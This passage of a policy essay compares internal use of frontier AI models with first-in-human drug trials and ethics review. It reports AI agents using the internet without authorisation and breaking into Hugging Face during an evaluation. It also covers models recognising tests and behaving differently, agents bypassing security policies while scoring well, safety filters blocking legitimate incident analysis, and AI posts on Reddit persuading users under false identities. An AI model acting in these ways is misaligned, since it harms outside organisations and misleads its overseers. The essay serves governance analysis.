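Neither state law defines "extensively", so their coverage is uncertain. The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, how long they use it or how far the company relies on its work. The federal bill's definition of deployment excludes internal use altogether. The bill would still place some duties on developers, but its ban on deployment without compliance would have no effect on a model used only inside the company.

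Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of change by imagining a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, with further training and new tools. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company may have judged each adjustment too small to report. The European code requires a new assessment when something important changes, such as the tools a model can use, but the developer still judges whether the change is big enough. Released products have versions because customers need them to stay reasonably stable, but a company has no such reason to keep an internal model fixed.

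The information gap may be the hardest to close. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if they knew which company to ask. They may have no way to learn that a model is in internal use unless the company or an employee tells them. With New York's register, officials there will know which companies to question, but not which models to ask about.

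The state laws also require reports of serious incidents, with different deadlines, and the events of July tested whether internal incidents would qualify. At a hearing in August, a California emergency services official said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why that was at least arguable. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They mainly doubted that the break-in showed such a risk, because it had caused limited financial harm and injured nobody. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm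 while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

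### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. He described this as an experiment. In February, Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general internal use for only 24 hours.

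The 14-day wait gives staff time to find problems before a new model starts to help design later models, which is the use that could affect those models most directly. But nobody outside Anthropic has to authorise that use when the 14 days end, and the company can change or drop the policy. By contrast, the MHRA has thirty days to make a first decision on a trial, and the sponsor cannot start the trial if the MHRA refuses.

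A fortnight may also be too short. At OpenAI, more than six weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorised use of the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in an evaluation, so a delay limited to capabilities research would not have prevented it. A company would presumably run evaluations of this kind during the delay.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it could lengthen the time in which a new model is used only inside the company. A safety measure may therefore create the gap between internal use and release that Stix and colleagues expected competition to create.

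### How far internal use resembles a first dose

Internal use of a model resembles the first dose of a drug in its timing, because either can harm people before the developer has decided whether to sell the product. The OpenAI research model shows this even more clearly than most failed drugs do, because nobody had planned to sell it.

The comparison is much weaker for the people at risk. Trial participants know that they are taking part, doctors monitor them for side effects, and the sponsor knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. Hugging Face had none of these protections. It had to detect and investigate the intrusion without knowing the source. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. The team used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. No developer could enrol every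 organisation that an escaped agent might reach, so protection would have to come mostly from limits on the model and the environment it runs in.

Restrictions on internal use also need care, because internal use is part of how developers make models safer. Kwon and Casper warn that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out which safeguards its models needed, and it would have learned less from a test with every safeguard switched on. Clinical trials also serve safety and still need permission, but a sponsor can first collect evidence from cells and animals. A test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities can provide the earliest evidence of risk while also being the first exposure to it. If a regulator required the results before allowing the test, the developer could not lawfully produce them.

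A two-stage rule could avoid this circularity. The developer would first have to show that its test environment was secure and monitored, much as a laboratory does before it works with dangerous organisms. It would then use the test results to apply for permission to use the model for real work. The second stage would resemble a clinical trial authorisation, but the first would have done more to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

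Either stage would be difficult to enforce. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists soon find faults in it, whether or not the company reports them. Internal use produces no such evidence until something goes badly wrong, and even then the victim may not know whom to blame. The most likely witnesses to an unapproved internal deployment are the developer's employees and contractors. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report their concerns, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from its protections. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's law.

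## Evidence required before first exposure

A drug company learns a good deal about a medicine before it asks to give it to anyone, and its application for a first-in-human trial has to set out that evidence. According to *Clinical trials for medicines*, the scientific part of the file has three main documents:

- The protocol is the plan of the trial. It covers the design, the statistics, the expected risks and benefits, and how staff will record and report harm.
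- The investigational medicinal product dossier describes the medicine itself. It explains how the company makes it and controls its quality, and what laboratory and animal studies found.
- The investigator's brochure summarises the evidence for the doctors who will run the trial. It also lists the serious reactions the sponsor expects, so that everyone can tell when a reaction is unexpected. The sponsor must check it at least once a year.

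The company must analyse the animal data critically rather than just list the results, justify any gaps and assess whether the medicine is safe for this particular trial. It must say whether each laboratory followed Good Laboratory Practice, the standard for running and recording safety studies. The material it gave to the animals must have impurities representative of those in the material it will give to people. Under the guidance, the company should preferably calculate its safety margin by comparing the amounts that reached the bloodstream, not the amounts administered.

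The *Clinical trials for medicines* page on expert advice gives examples of medicines for which the MHRA and the ethics committee may consult outside experts. They include a new compound that acts on the immune system through a poorly understood target, one that sets off a chain reaction the body may not be able to damp down, and one so specific to humans that animal tests are unlikely to predict its effects. The company checks its own medicine against these criteria. If it thinks the trial needs expert review, it must tell the MHRA at least 28 days before applying and write a separate document for the experts. This document justifies the starting dose, the time between doses given to different participants, the choice of volunteers and the facilities at the trial site, all of which came into question after a trial in London in March 2006.

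### Two ways to choose a first dose

The first dose is hard to justify because nobody has taken the drug yet. Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* describes the usual method, which American guidance set out in 2005. Researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. They convert it into a human equivalent, generally by comparing body surface area, and by default use the species that gives the lowest figure. They then divide by a safety factor, usually ten or more, and may adjust the result based on the dose at which the drug starts to act.

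A trial of anle138b, a drug that researchers had tested in mice with a version of Parkinson's disease, illustrates the calculation. According to *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b*, rats could take 50 mg per kilogram each day without observed harm. Dividing by 6.2, the standard factor for rats, gives a human equivalent of 8.1 mg per kilogram. Monkeys tolerated the equivalent of 40.3 mg per kilogram in humans, so the researchers used the lower rat figure. They divided it by a safety factor of ten to get about 0.8 mg per kilogram, or roughly 50 mg for a person who weighs 60 kg.

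This method depends on the animals reacting to the drug much as people do. If the drug hardly acts on the test species, the animals will tolerate very high doses, and the calculation will allow a high dose in people too. The alternative is to start from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in people. They estimate it from experiments on human cells and from how tightly the drug binds to its target. Sims, who worked at AstraZeneca and sat on an industry task force on early trials, thought it better to start with the lowest dose likely to be active than with the highest dose that seemed safe.

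The two methods gave very different results for TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped to use against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Antibodies are proteins that bind to specific targets. TGN1412 bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct immune responses. It could activate these cells without the other signal they normally need. Experiments in rodents suggested that it would act mainly on regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system.

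Sims worked through the figures after the trial:

| Basis of the dose | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without observed harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent of that dose | 16 |
| Human equivalent after a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose actually given | 0.1 |
| Lowest effective concentration in a test on human T cells | about 0.003 |
| Dose that would occupy about 10% of CD28 receptors | about 0.001 |

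TeGenero's dose was about 100 times higher than the dose implied by the minimum anticipated effect. This is hard to reconcile with Attarwala's statement in *TGN1412* (2010) that TeGenero took that effect into account. The dose looked cautious by the usual method because it was 500 times lower than the dose the monkeys had tolerated and 160 times lower than the human equivalent of that dose.

The share of receptors that a drug occupies depends on its concentration and on how tightly it binds:

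share of receptors occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

A drug occupies a fraction C ÷ (C + K) of its receptors, where C is the concentration of unbound drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. The first dose of TGN1412, 0.1 mg per kilogram, is 7 mg for a 70 kg man. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, of which about 17.8 remains unbound. K for TGN1412 was 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the dose would have occupied 17.8 ÷ (17.8 + 1.88), or about 90%, of the CD28 receptors.

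According to Sims, 90% receptor occupancy may be appropriate for a drug that blocks a receptor, but occupancy below 10% may be safer for one that activates CD28. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported laboratory measurements under the same conditions. Its estimate was lower, at about 45% to 80%, but still several times the 10% level.

The minimum-effect method also needs judgement. The human-cell test in the table used the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived TGN1412, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength. Sims concluded that no simple formula existed and that researchers would have to work out the dose case by case.

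### Six men at Northwick Park

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives a timeline of the TGN1412 trial. Parexel, a contractor, ran the trial in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital. At 8:00 on 13 March 2006, staff gave the first healthy volunteer his infusion, then dosed the others at ten-minute intervals. Six men had received TGN1412 by 9:00, and two other volunteers received a placebo.

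The men fell ill within one to two hours. Attarwala writes that the first was already showing symptoms when staff dosed the last. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of signalling proteins that causes severe inflammation. All six went into intensive care 12 to 16 hours after their infusions. At least four had multiple organ failure, according to the review *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. All six survived.

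TeGenero's trial had all the approvals it needed. The MHRA's medical assessor described the balance of benefit and risk for healthy volunteers as favourable, and did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the interval between doses, or the time it would take to get immune test results. The ethics committee asked for a clinical immunologist's view. Only one of the three responses it received addressed the trial's design, and that one was on TeGenero's headed paper. It mentioned the danger of a cytokine reaction but rated the risk as low. The reviewers therefore knew about the kind of harm that followed, and accepted the company's estimate that it was unlikely.

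The MHRA found that the manufacturer had made the drug properly and that Parexel had followed the approved protocol. The government then appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, to look at the wider lessons. The group concluded in its final report that the laboratory and animal studies met the regulatory requirements of the time but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans". The MHRA had not conceded this in its own final report, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006).

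### Could the reviewers have known?

In the monkeys that TeGenero used, the type of T cell that caused the storm in humans does not carry CD28, so the drug could not activate it. Nobody knew this crucial fact in 2006, so reviewers could not have found it in the file. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, another review, says that working out the science took six years. A regulator that had asked for more tests in the same monkeys would probably have received more reassuring results.

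But there were warnings. In a November 2005 report on drug safety, the Academy of Medical Sciences had pointed out that most antibodies are so selective for their human target that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several MHRA staff contributed to the report in a personal capacity. According to Attarwala, TeGenero's investigator's brochure cited no source for its statement that the monkeys' CD28 receptors were identical to human ones. Low levels of cytokines had also appeared in the monkey studies. The human-cell experiment that Sims used to estimate a lower dose dated from 2003.

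The short interval between doses was a mistake regardless of this biology. If staff had waited several hours after the first infusion, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. This is a strong reason to ask how much harm a trial would do if the evidence in its file were wrong.

Judging the whole system by this case would be unfair. The expert group described the outcome as "unprecedented in the history of clinical trials" (quoted in O'Donnell, 2007, *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform*). However, much of the good record before it came from ordinary chemical drugs. The Royal Statistical Society noted that the MHRA had approved only 40 first-in-human antibody trials since May 2004. There was therefore much less experience to support confidence in a new kind of antibody.

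A low first dose would not have prevented every disaster. Fialuridine, an American drug for hepatitis B, had passed tests in several animal species at doses a hundred times higher than those given to people. A pilot study in 43 patients, who took it for two or four weeks, did not at first reveal liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, a patient developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the trial, but seven more patients became severely ill, and five people died. The original animal studies had been too short to reveal the damage. Attarwala reports that when researchers later tested the drug in woodchucks infected with a similar virus, the same kind of damage began to appear from about the twelfth week.

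### What changed after the trial

From 1 May 2006 the MHRA would not authorise a first-in-human trial of an antibody, or of certain other new drugs that act on the immune system, without advice from the Commission on Human Medicines. It also applied this policy to six trials that were approved or awaiting approval but had not yet started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend them until the commission had advised.

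The Expert Scientific Group published 22 recommendations in December 2006. It recommended that researchers give a new high-risk drug to one person at a time, with a period of observation before the next, and take a broader approach to setting the starting dose that includes the minimum anticipated effect. It also wanted the MHRA to have a standing panel of experts to consult. That panel was soon reviewing applications, according to PharmaTimes' *CHMP quick to react on first-in-man trials, notes MHRA official*. European guidance on first-in-human trials followed in 2007, and regulators revised it in 2017.

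The Royal Statistical Society wanted both sponsors and the MHRA to rate the risk of every proposed dose as low, medium or high, taking into account how far they trusted the animal data. A high rating would rule out healthy volunteers. The society also asked for numerical estimates of risk instead of words such as "low", and for a written justification of the interval between participants.

Later trials show how the two dose calculations can be used together. ERY974 is an antibody that directs T cells against tumours, so it carries some of the same dangers as TGN1412. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports a dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram from the minimum-effect method and 3.2 from animal tests. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results give more reason to trust the answer. The researchers chose 3 nanograms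 per kilogram, more than 30,000 times lower than the dose of TGN1412, although the two drugs differ too much for a direct comparison of risk.

### What developers know before staff use a model

An AI developer also has evidence before its staff start using a new model. It can compare each snapshot's test results with those of earlier models and examine how the model behaves in simulated tasks. These checks can miss important behaviour, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

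Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would describe the safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue that the model is safe to deploy. They designed it as a common format for the California, New York and EU rules. Their definition of internal use includes publicly released models if staff have a version with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. This is sensible because the same model may be much more dangerous with its filters off.

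A risk report has similar contents to the drug dossier, but it may appear only after the first exposure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists a risk report on Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in April 2026. Staff had already been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic may have assessed the risks privately before they started, but outsiders could not check its reasoning beforehand.

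The evidence may also come from a different version of the model than the one in use. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview while staff worked with it, so results from an early snapshot might not have applied to a later one.

Some researchers want developers to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for other dangerous technologies. A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lays out an example for frontier AI as a diagram that readers can trace from the main goal to the supporting research.

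A safety case makes assumptions easier to find, but it can't show that they are true. If TeGenero had written one for TGN1412, the main claim would have been that 0.1 mg per kilogram was a safe first dose. That would have depended on a second claim, that monkeys respond to the drug as people do, supported by the similarity of their receptors. A reviewer could have seen how much the case depended on the monkey data and asked for tests on human cells. But the reviewer might also have found the argument convincing, since nobody knew that the relevant monkey cells lacked the receptor.

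Safety cases for frontier AI are still at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that guidance on fitting risk analysis results into a safety case remains underdeveloped, and asks how developers could apply more consistent standards for acceptable risk. At present, two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that a safety case has to cover a system's whole life, but that work on AI has tended to focus on the decision to deploy.

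### Why test scores do not predict harm

AI developers have no validated way to convert a test score into an expected amount of harm, whereas drug researchers can convert a rat's dose into a rough human equivalent.

A score may not measure what its name suggests. The HarmBench benchmark (a standard set of test questions) gives each model a single score for how well it refuses harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several underlying traits predicted models' responses much better than one did. The score may still help rank models by overall safety, but it does not isolate a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

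*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four tests for AI agents, found that the choice of benchmark can also change which model looks safest. One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the models in the audit. Another, AgentHarm, did better. Its scores correlated with resistance to attempts to break a model's safeguards, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge. However, the estimate was uncertain, and the two tests partly measure the same thing.

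*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks that the designers had already defined, and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A toxicity score that falls by half does not necessarily mean half as much harm.

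Yu and colleagues suggest a correction for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Its refusal rates were similar for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in their data. The formula gives about seven unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries, against one about self-harm.

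This is a useful step towards a conversion, but it estimates how often a model complies, not whether anyone gets hurt. It also needs data on what users ask for, which a developer does not have before anyone has used the model. For an agent that works inside a company for hours at a time, it is unclear what should count as one request.

Harm can also depend on what people do with a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares many current tests to experiments *in vitro*, because they assess a model's answers in isolation. Such tests can miss harm that develops over a long exchange. The paper proposes instead measuring which malicious tasks a person can accomplish with the model's help. This would be closer to real use, but it would also expose people to the model and would need safeguards.

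*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well while bypassing a security policy or skipping a required user confirmation. A scorer who checks only whether the agent finished the task will record a success. Evaluators can catch these failures by reading the logs, which is slower than counting correct answers but closer to how doctors observe a trial volunteer.

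The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between results before deployment and behaviour in the real world an "evaluation gap". It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. To close the gap, researchers would need many cases in which they knew both a model's test results and the harm it later caused. This evidence will accumulate slowly because the worst harms are rare and developers keep changing their models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, advises test designers to state which decision a score should support before they treat a difference in scores as meaningful.

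### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which was which. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in each family did best.

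This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on both points. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. In experiments, altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour.

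*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested that the results seemed unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, cautions against treating awareness of being tested as a single ability. Anyone making a safety claim therefore needs to state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

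If a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, its results mislead in the same way as the TGN1412 monkey studies, in which the animals stayed healthy because the drug could not activate the relevant cells. More tests of the same kind would add little in either case. Tests on human cells gave a better warning about TGN1412. Records of a model's real work may likewise give a better warning about AI, but a developer can collect them only after the model has started that work.

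### What could count as a dose of AI

If nobody can predict harm from a score, the developer can at least limit how much the model can do at first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the frontier shifts with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment as well as with technical progress. Those three factors, along with running time and the number of copies, could partly serve as the equivalent of a drug's dose.

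| Possible measure | How it increases the risk | Why it is an imperfect dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | A model with a web browser or the ability to run code can act on other systems. | Many tools are either on or off, and one tool may give access to others. |
| Permissions | They determine which files, accounts and systems the model can reach. | The model may obtain permissions that nobody gave it. |
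| Running time | The model can take more steps before anyone checks its work. | A fast model can do serious damage within minutes. |
| Number of copies | More copies can make more attempts, and they may work together. | Cooperation could make the risk grow faster than the number of copies. |

None of these measures gives a single number like milligrams per kilogram. One copy with an administrator's password could be more dangerous than a thousand copies that can only read public documents. A regulator would probably have to set a limit on each measure and then consider the combination. Medicine has a milder version of this difficulty. Sims pointed out that some drugs have little effect below a certain dose and a large effect just above it.

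AI developers may find it easier to adopt the reasoning behind the minimum anticipated effect than the calculation. A developer that gives a model wide access because no test found a problem is using the same logic as a trial that bases its starting dose on the highest dose without observed harm. It could instead begin with the least access that allows useful work, such as one copy that can read a single project but cannot change it or reach the internet. Someone would review the logs before more staff received access. The company would face delays and lose some useful work, but it would limit the damage if the tests had missed a problem.

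The developer would also need evidence that the limits on the model's access work, since they failed in OpenAI's July evaluations. Drug researchers measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream because they cannot determine this from the dose on the label. An AI developer would similarly have to record which systems its model reached and compare them with those it was supposed to have access to.

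## Ethics review and consent

In the UK, a research ethics committee considers whether a trial treats its volunteers fairly. A trial with a carefully chosen dose can still be unfair if, for example, the information leaflet plays down a risk or the payment is so high that people in debt feel unable to refuse.

### Who sits on the committee and what it decides

Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, the authority that oversees ethics committees appoints their members, so a sponsor does not choose the people who judge its trial. At least five members must attend the meeting, in person or remotely, and one of them must be a lay member, defined as someone with no formal qualification or professional experience in clinical research or healthcare. This definition excludes a retired nurse, for example.

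Until April 2026, at least seven members of a research ethics committee had to attend a meeting to review a clinical trial. The Health Research Authority (HRA) says in its guidance *Research Ethics Committees that review clinical trials* that it still intends to arrange meetings of seven or more, and that the lower minimum will not reduce the quality of review. A couple of absences are now less likely to delay a trial, but fewer people may be present to notice a problem. Scottish committees that review trials in adults who lack mental capacity keep their own rules.

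The committee must consider whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and inconveniences. It counts benefits to the participants and to other people affected by the same condition. It also considers how dangerous the condition is and how far the trial departs from normal care, so a risk that is reasonable for patients with an untreatable cancer could be too high for healthy volunteers. The committee also examines how the researchers will obtain consent and protect the interests of participants and the general public.

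The older rules gave committees a longer list of matters to consider, including insurance, compensation for injury, payments to participants and recruitment arrangements. These subjects remain relevant under the new text. Sponsors still submit everything they plan to tell participants, with proof of insurance where it applies, and every trial must have insurance or indemnity covering all the sponsor's and investigator's liabilities. A committee can presumably still object to a misleading advertisement or an excessive payment, because either could undermine consent.

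### Why the MHRA's authorisation is not enough

The ethics committee's favourable opinion and the MHRA's authorisation are separate legal conditions, though sponsors normally apply for both at once. Under the earlier rules, which CT Toolkit reproduces, both bodies had to conclude that the expected benefits justified the risks. Under the current rules, the committee makes that judgement and the MHRA considers safety. The two tasks still overlap, because the committee needs to know how large the risks are to weigh them against the benefits.

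The regulations give no reason for this division, but there is a good one. A pharmacologist can estimate how likely a new painkiller is to damage the liver. But the MHRA's scientists have no special authority on whether a slightly better painkiller is worth that risk, because that is not a question of pharmacology.

The separation between the ethics committee and the MHRA matters most in lower-risk trials that use the notification scheme. The MHRA can authorise these trials without a full assessment, so the committee may be the only body that examines the whole plan.

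### Simpler consent since 2026

Before people agree to join a trial, researchers must explain its nature, significance, implications and risks. Participants can withdraw at any time without penalty. Since April 2026, sponsors have been able to propose simpler ways to obtain and record consent if the trial uses only authorised medicines within the terms of their authorisation, patients receive them as part of routine care, and the trial requires no extra treatment or tests.

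The HRA illustrates this with a hypothetical trial comparing two standard painkillers after surgery. Patients watch a short video on a tablet before their operation, ask questions, and sign on the screen. The sponsor must justify these arrangements in the trial plan, and an ethics committee must approve them. Researchers still can't presume consent or enrol everyone who fails to opt out.

This relaxation applies only to medicines that doctors already prescribe. It would be a weak precedent for a new AI model, whose risks are much less familiar.

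### Who would have to consent to an AI test

Employees who use an unreleased model know they are using it, so they could in principle consent to the risk, but they may find it hard to refuse a tool their employer wants tested. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safeguards for medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. Researchers should not select people because they are vulnerable or unable to refuse, and should let anyone leave without penalty. An AI developer could adopt both rules for its staff, but it would still not have consent from people outside the company, who were the ones at risk in the attack on Hugging Face.

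Pilot users are often organisations, as they were with Mythos Preview. A company that signs a contract can weigh the risks to its own business, but its customers may not know that an unreleased model is handling their data. The EU's AI Act has consent rules for some tests in real-world conditions.

Paid red-teamers may have to read descriptions of violence or abuse, because part of their work is testing whether a model will produce them. They are in much the same position as paid volunteers in a phase 1 trial, and the protections for challenge studies would suit them with little change. Sen and colleagues list health screening, follow-up care for people who withdraw, and payment in proportion to time and inconvenience, but not so high that it sways the decision to take part.

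Outsiders affected by AI tests have not consented to them. They include the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into and anyone who unknowingly talks to a model under test. In 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who did not know they were talking to a model.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, to measure how persuasive AI was outside the laboratory.

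For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. The account usually waited about a quarter of an hour before posting it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, reports the results for three versions of the system:

| Version | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
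| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18% |
| Community-aligned | A model trained on replies that had earned deltas in the past | 9% |
| Human comparison | Ordinary replies on the forum | 3% |

The AI replies were clearly more persuasive than the average human reply. The exact rates are less certain, because the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the true rates would be lower. The profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, made no clear difference. A model read up to 100 of each person's past posts and comments to guess personal details. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI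 Experiment* reports that the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that 43% claimed some personal or professional identity. The researchers had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful, but this check depended on people who wanted the experiment to continue.

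### What the university's committee advised

A faculty ethics committee at the university reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four proposed studies. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform participants beforehand, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The university told 404 Media that the recommendations were not legally binding, but the researchers' summary described the study as approved by the ethics committee.

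The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first defended the study as too important not to do, then apologised and decided not to publish the results.

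It remains unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and only then started the experiment. But according to the moderators, the university also gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The faculty committee has since promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before experiments.

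The committee members in Zurich identified the study's main problems seven months before the first comment appeared, but they had no power to stop the study. In a UK trial of a medicine, the committee could have turned its advice into conditions, and starting the trial without meeting them would have been an offence.

Even a binding review might have missed some of what followed. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says a study may go ahead without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably took the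 study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that as a reviewer she might not have foreseen it. A committee can learn from a drug trial's plan what participants will receive, whereas in this experiment a model generated the text after the review was over.

### Persuasion studies with consent

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with the participants' consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to either a human or an AI without being told which. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford and the Research Assurance Board at AISI approved the research. An earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), went through both kinds of review and a third at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

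People can consent to a study even when researchers deliberately tell them falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate. Those who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received corrections before they left. MIT's ethics committee classed the work as exempt.

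These studies weaken the Zurich team's argument that it had to hide the experiment. The team was right that paid participants who know someone is watching may behave differently from people on a real forum, so laboratory results call for some caution. But it could still have asked the forum's moderators for permission first.

AISI's board and the university committees reviewed research on people who had signed up for a study. Allowing a developer's staff to start using a new model is a separate decision, and UK law does not generally require an ethics opinion for it.

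### When refusal gives no protection

Consent protects a drug volunteer because anyone who refuses does not get the drug. A company that refused to take part in an AI test could still be exposed to the model, because both would be connected to the same internet. The developer also would not know in advance whom to ask. If it needed everyone's agreement, one objector could stop the work, and if it needed only some people's, the rest would be exposed to a risk they had not accepted.

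A 2021 experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system, had the same difficulty. Sen and colleagues describe how researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether the project's reviewers would catch it. The researchers did not tell the software's maintainers, who in any case could not have consented for everyone whose computer might have run the code.

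Someone can occasionally consent on a group's behalf. Hurst compares Reddit's moderators to a school's administration, which researchers must ask before they study the pupils. Such consent works for a community with recognised boundaries and someone in charge. For risks that could reach anyone online, the nearest equivalent to the moderators would be a government or a regulator.

Medical research can also put people at risk without their consent, though on a small scale. A volunteer in a challenge study can infect a neighbour, whom the volunteer's consent does not cover. Researchers are expected to warn participants about this danger and monitor them to stop the disease spreading. The neighbour relies on containment and on reviewers who check it before the study starts.

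### Trials that cannot easily ask everyone

A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent to join an emergency trial, and doctors may not be able to find a relative in time. UK law lets doctors enrol an adult who cannot consent if the treatment is urgent, it is not reasonably practicable to get a representative's agreement first, and an ethics committee has approved the procedure in advance. There must also be grounds to expect that the medicine's benefit to the patient will outweigh its risks, or that it will carry no risk at all.

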